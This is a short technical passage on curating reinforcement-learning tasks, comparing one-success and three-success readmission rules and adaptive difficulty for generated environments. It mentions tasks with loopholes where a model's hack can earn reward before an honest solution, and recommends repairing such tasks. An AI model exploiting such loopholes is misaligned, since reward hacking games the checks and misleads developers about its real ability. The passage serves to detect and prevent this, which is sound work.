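The one-success rule recovers more hard tasks, but it also readmits some on which a hack could easily earn reward before an honest solution does. The three-success rule mostly readmits tasks that the model can solve several times in every 64 attempts. It suits tasks whose tests may have loopholes, while the one-success rule suits mathematics problems with reliable answer keys. Under either rule, a hack during the re-test is a reason to repair the task before readmitting it, even if other attempts solved it honestly.

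When a program generates the tasks, the developer can lower their difficulty before dropping them. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for design tasks. In one of its environments, the difficulty setting falls by one when every attempt fails and rises by one when every attempt succeeds. An environment is temporarily retired if its success rate stays at zero for five steps. Tasks taken from real projects have no such setting, so if one still has no honest success after several re-tests, inspecting it for defects is probably more useful than running more attempts.
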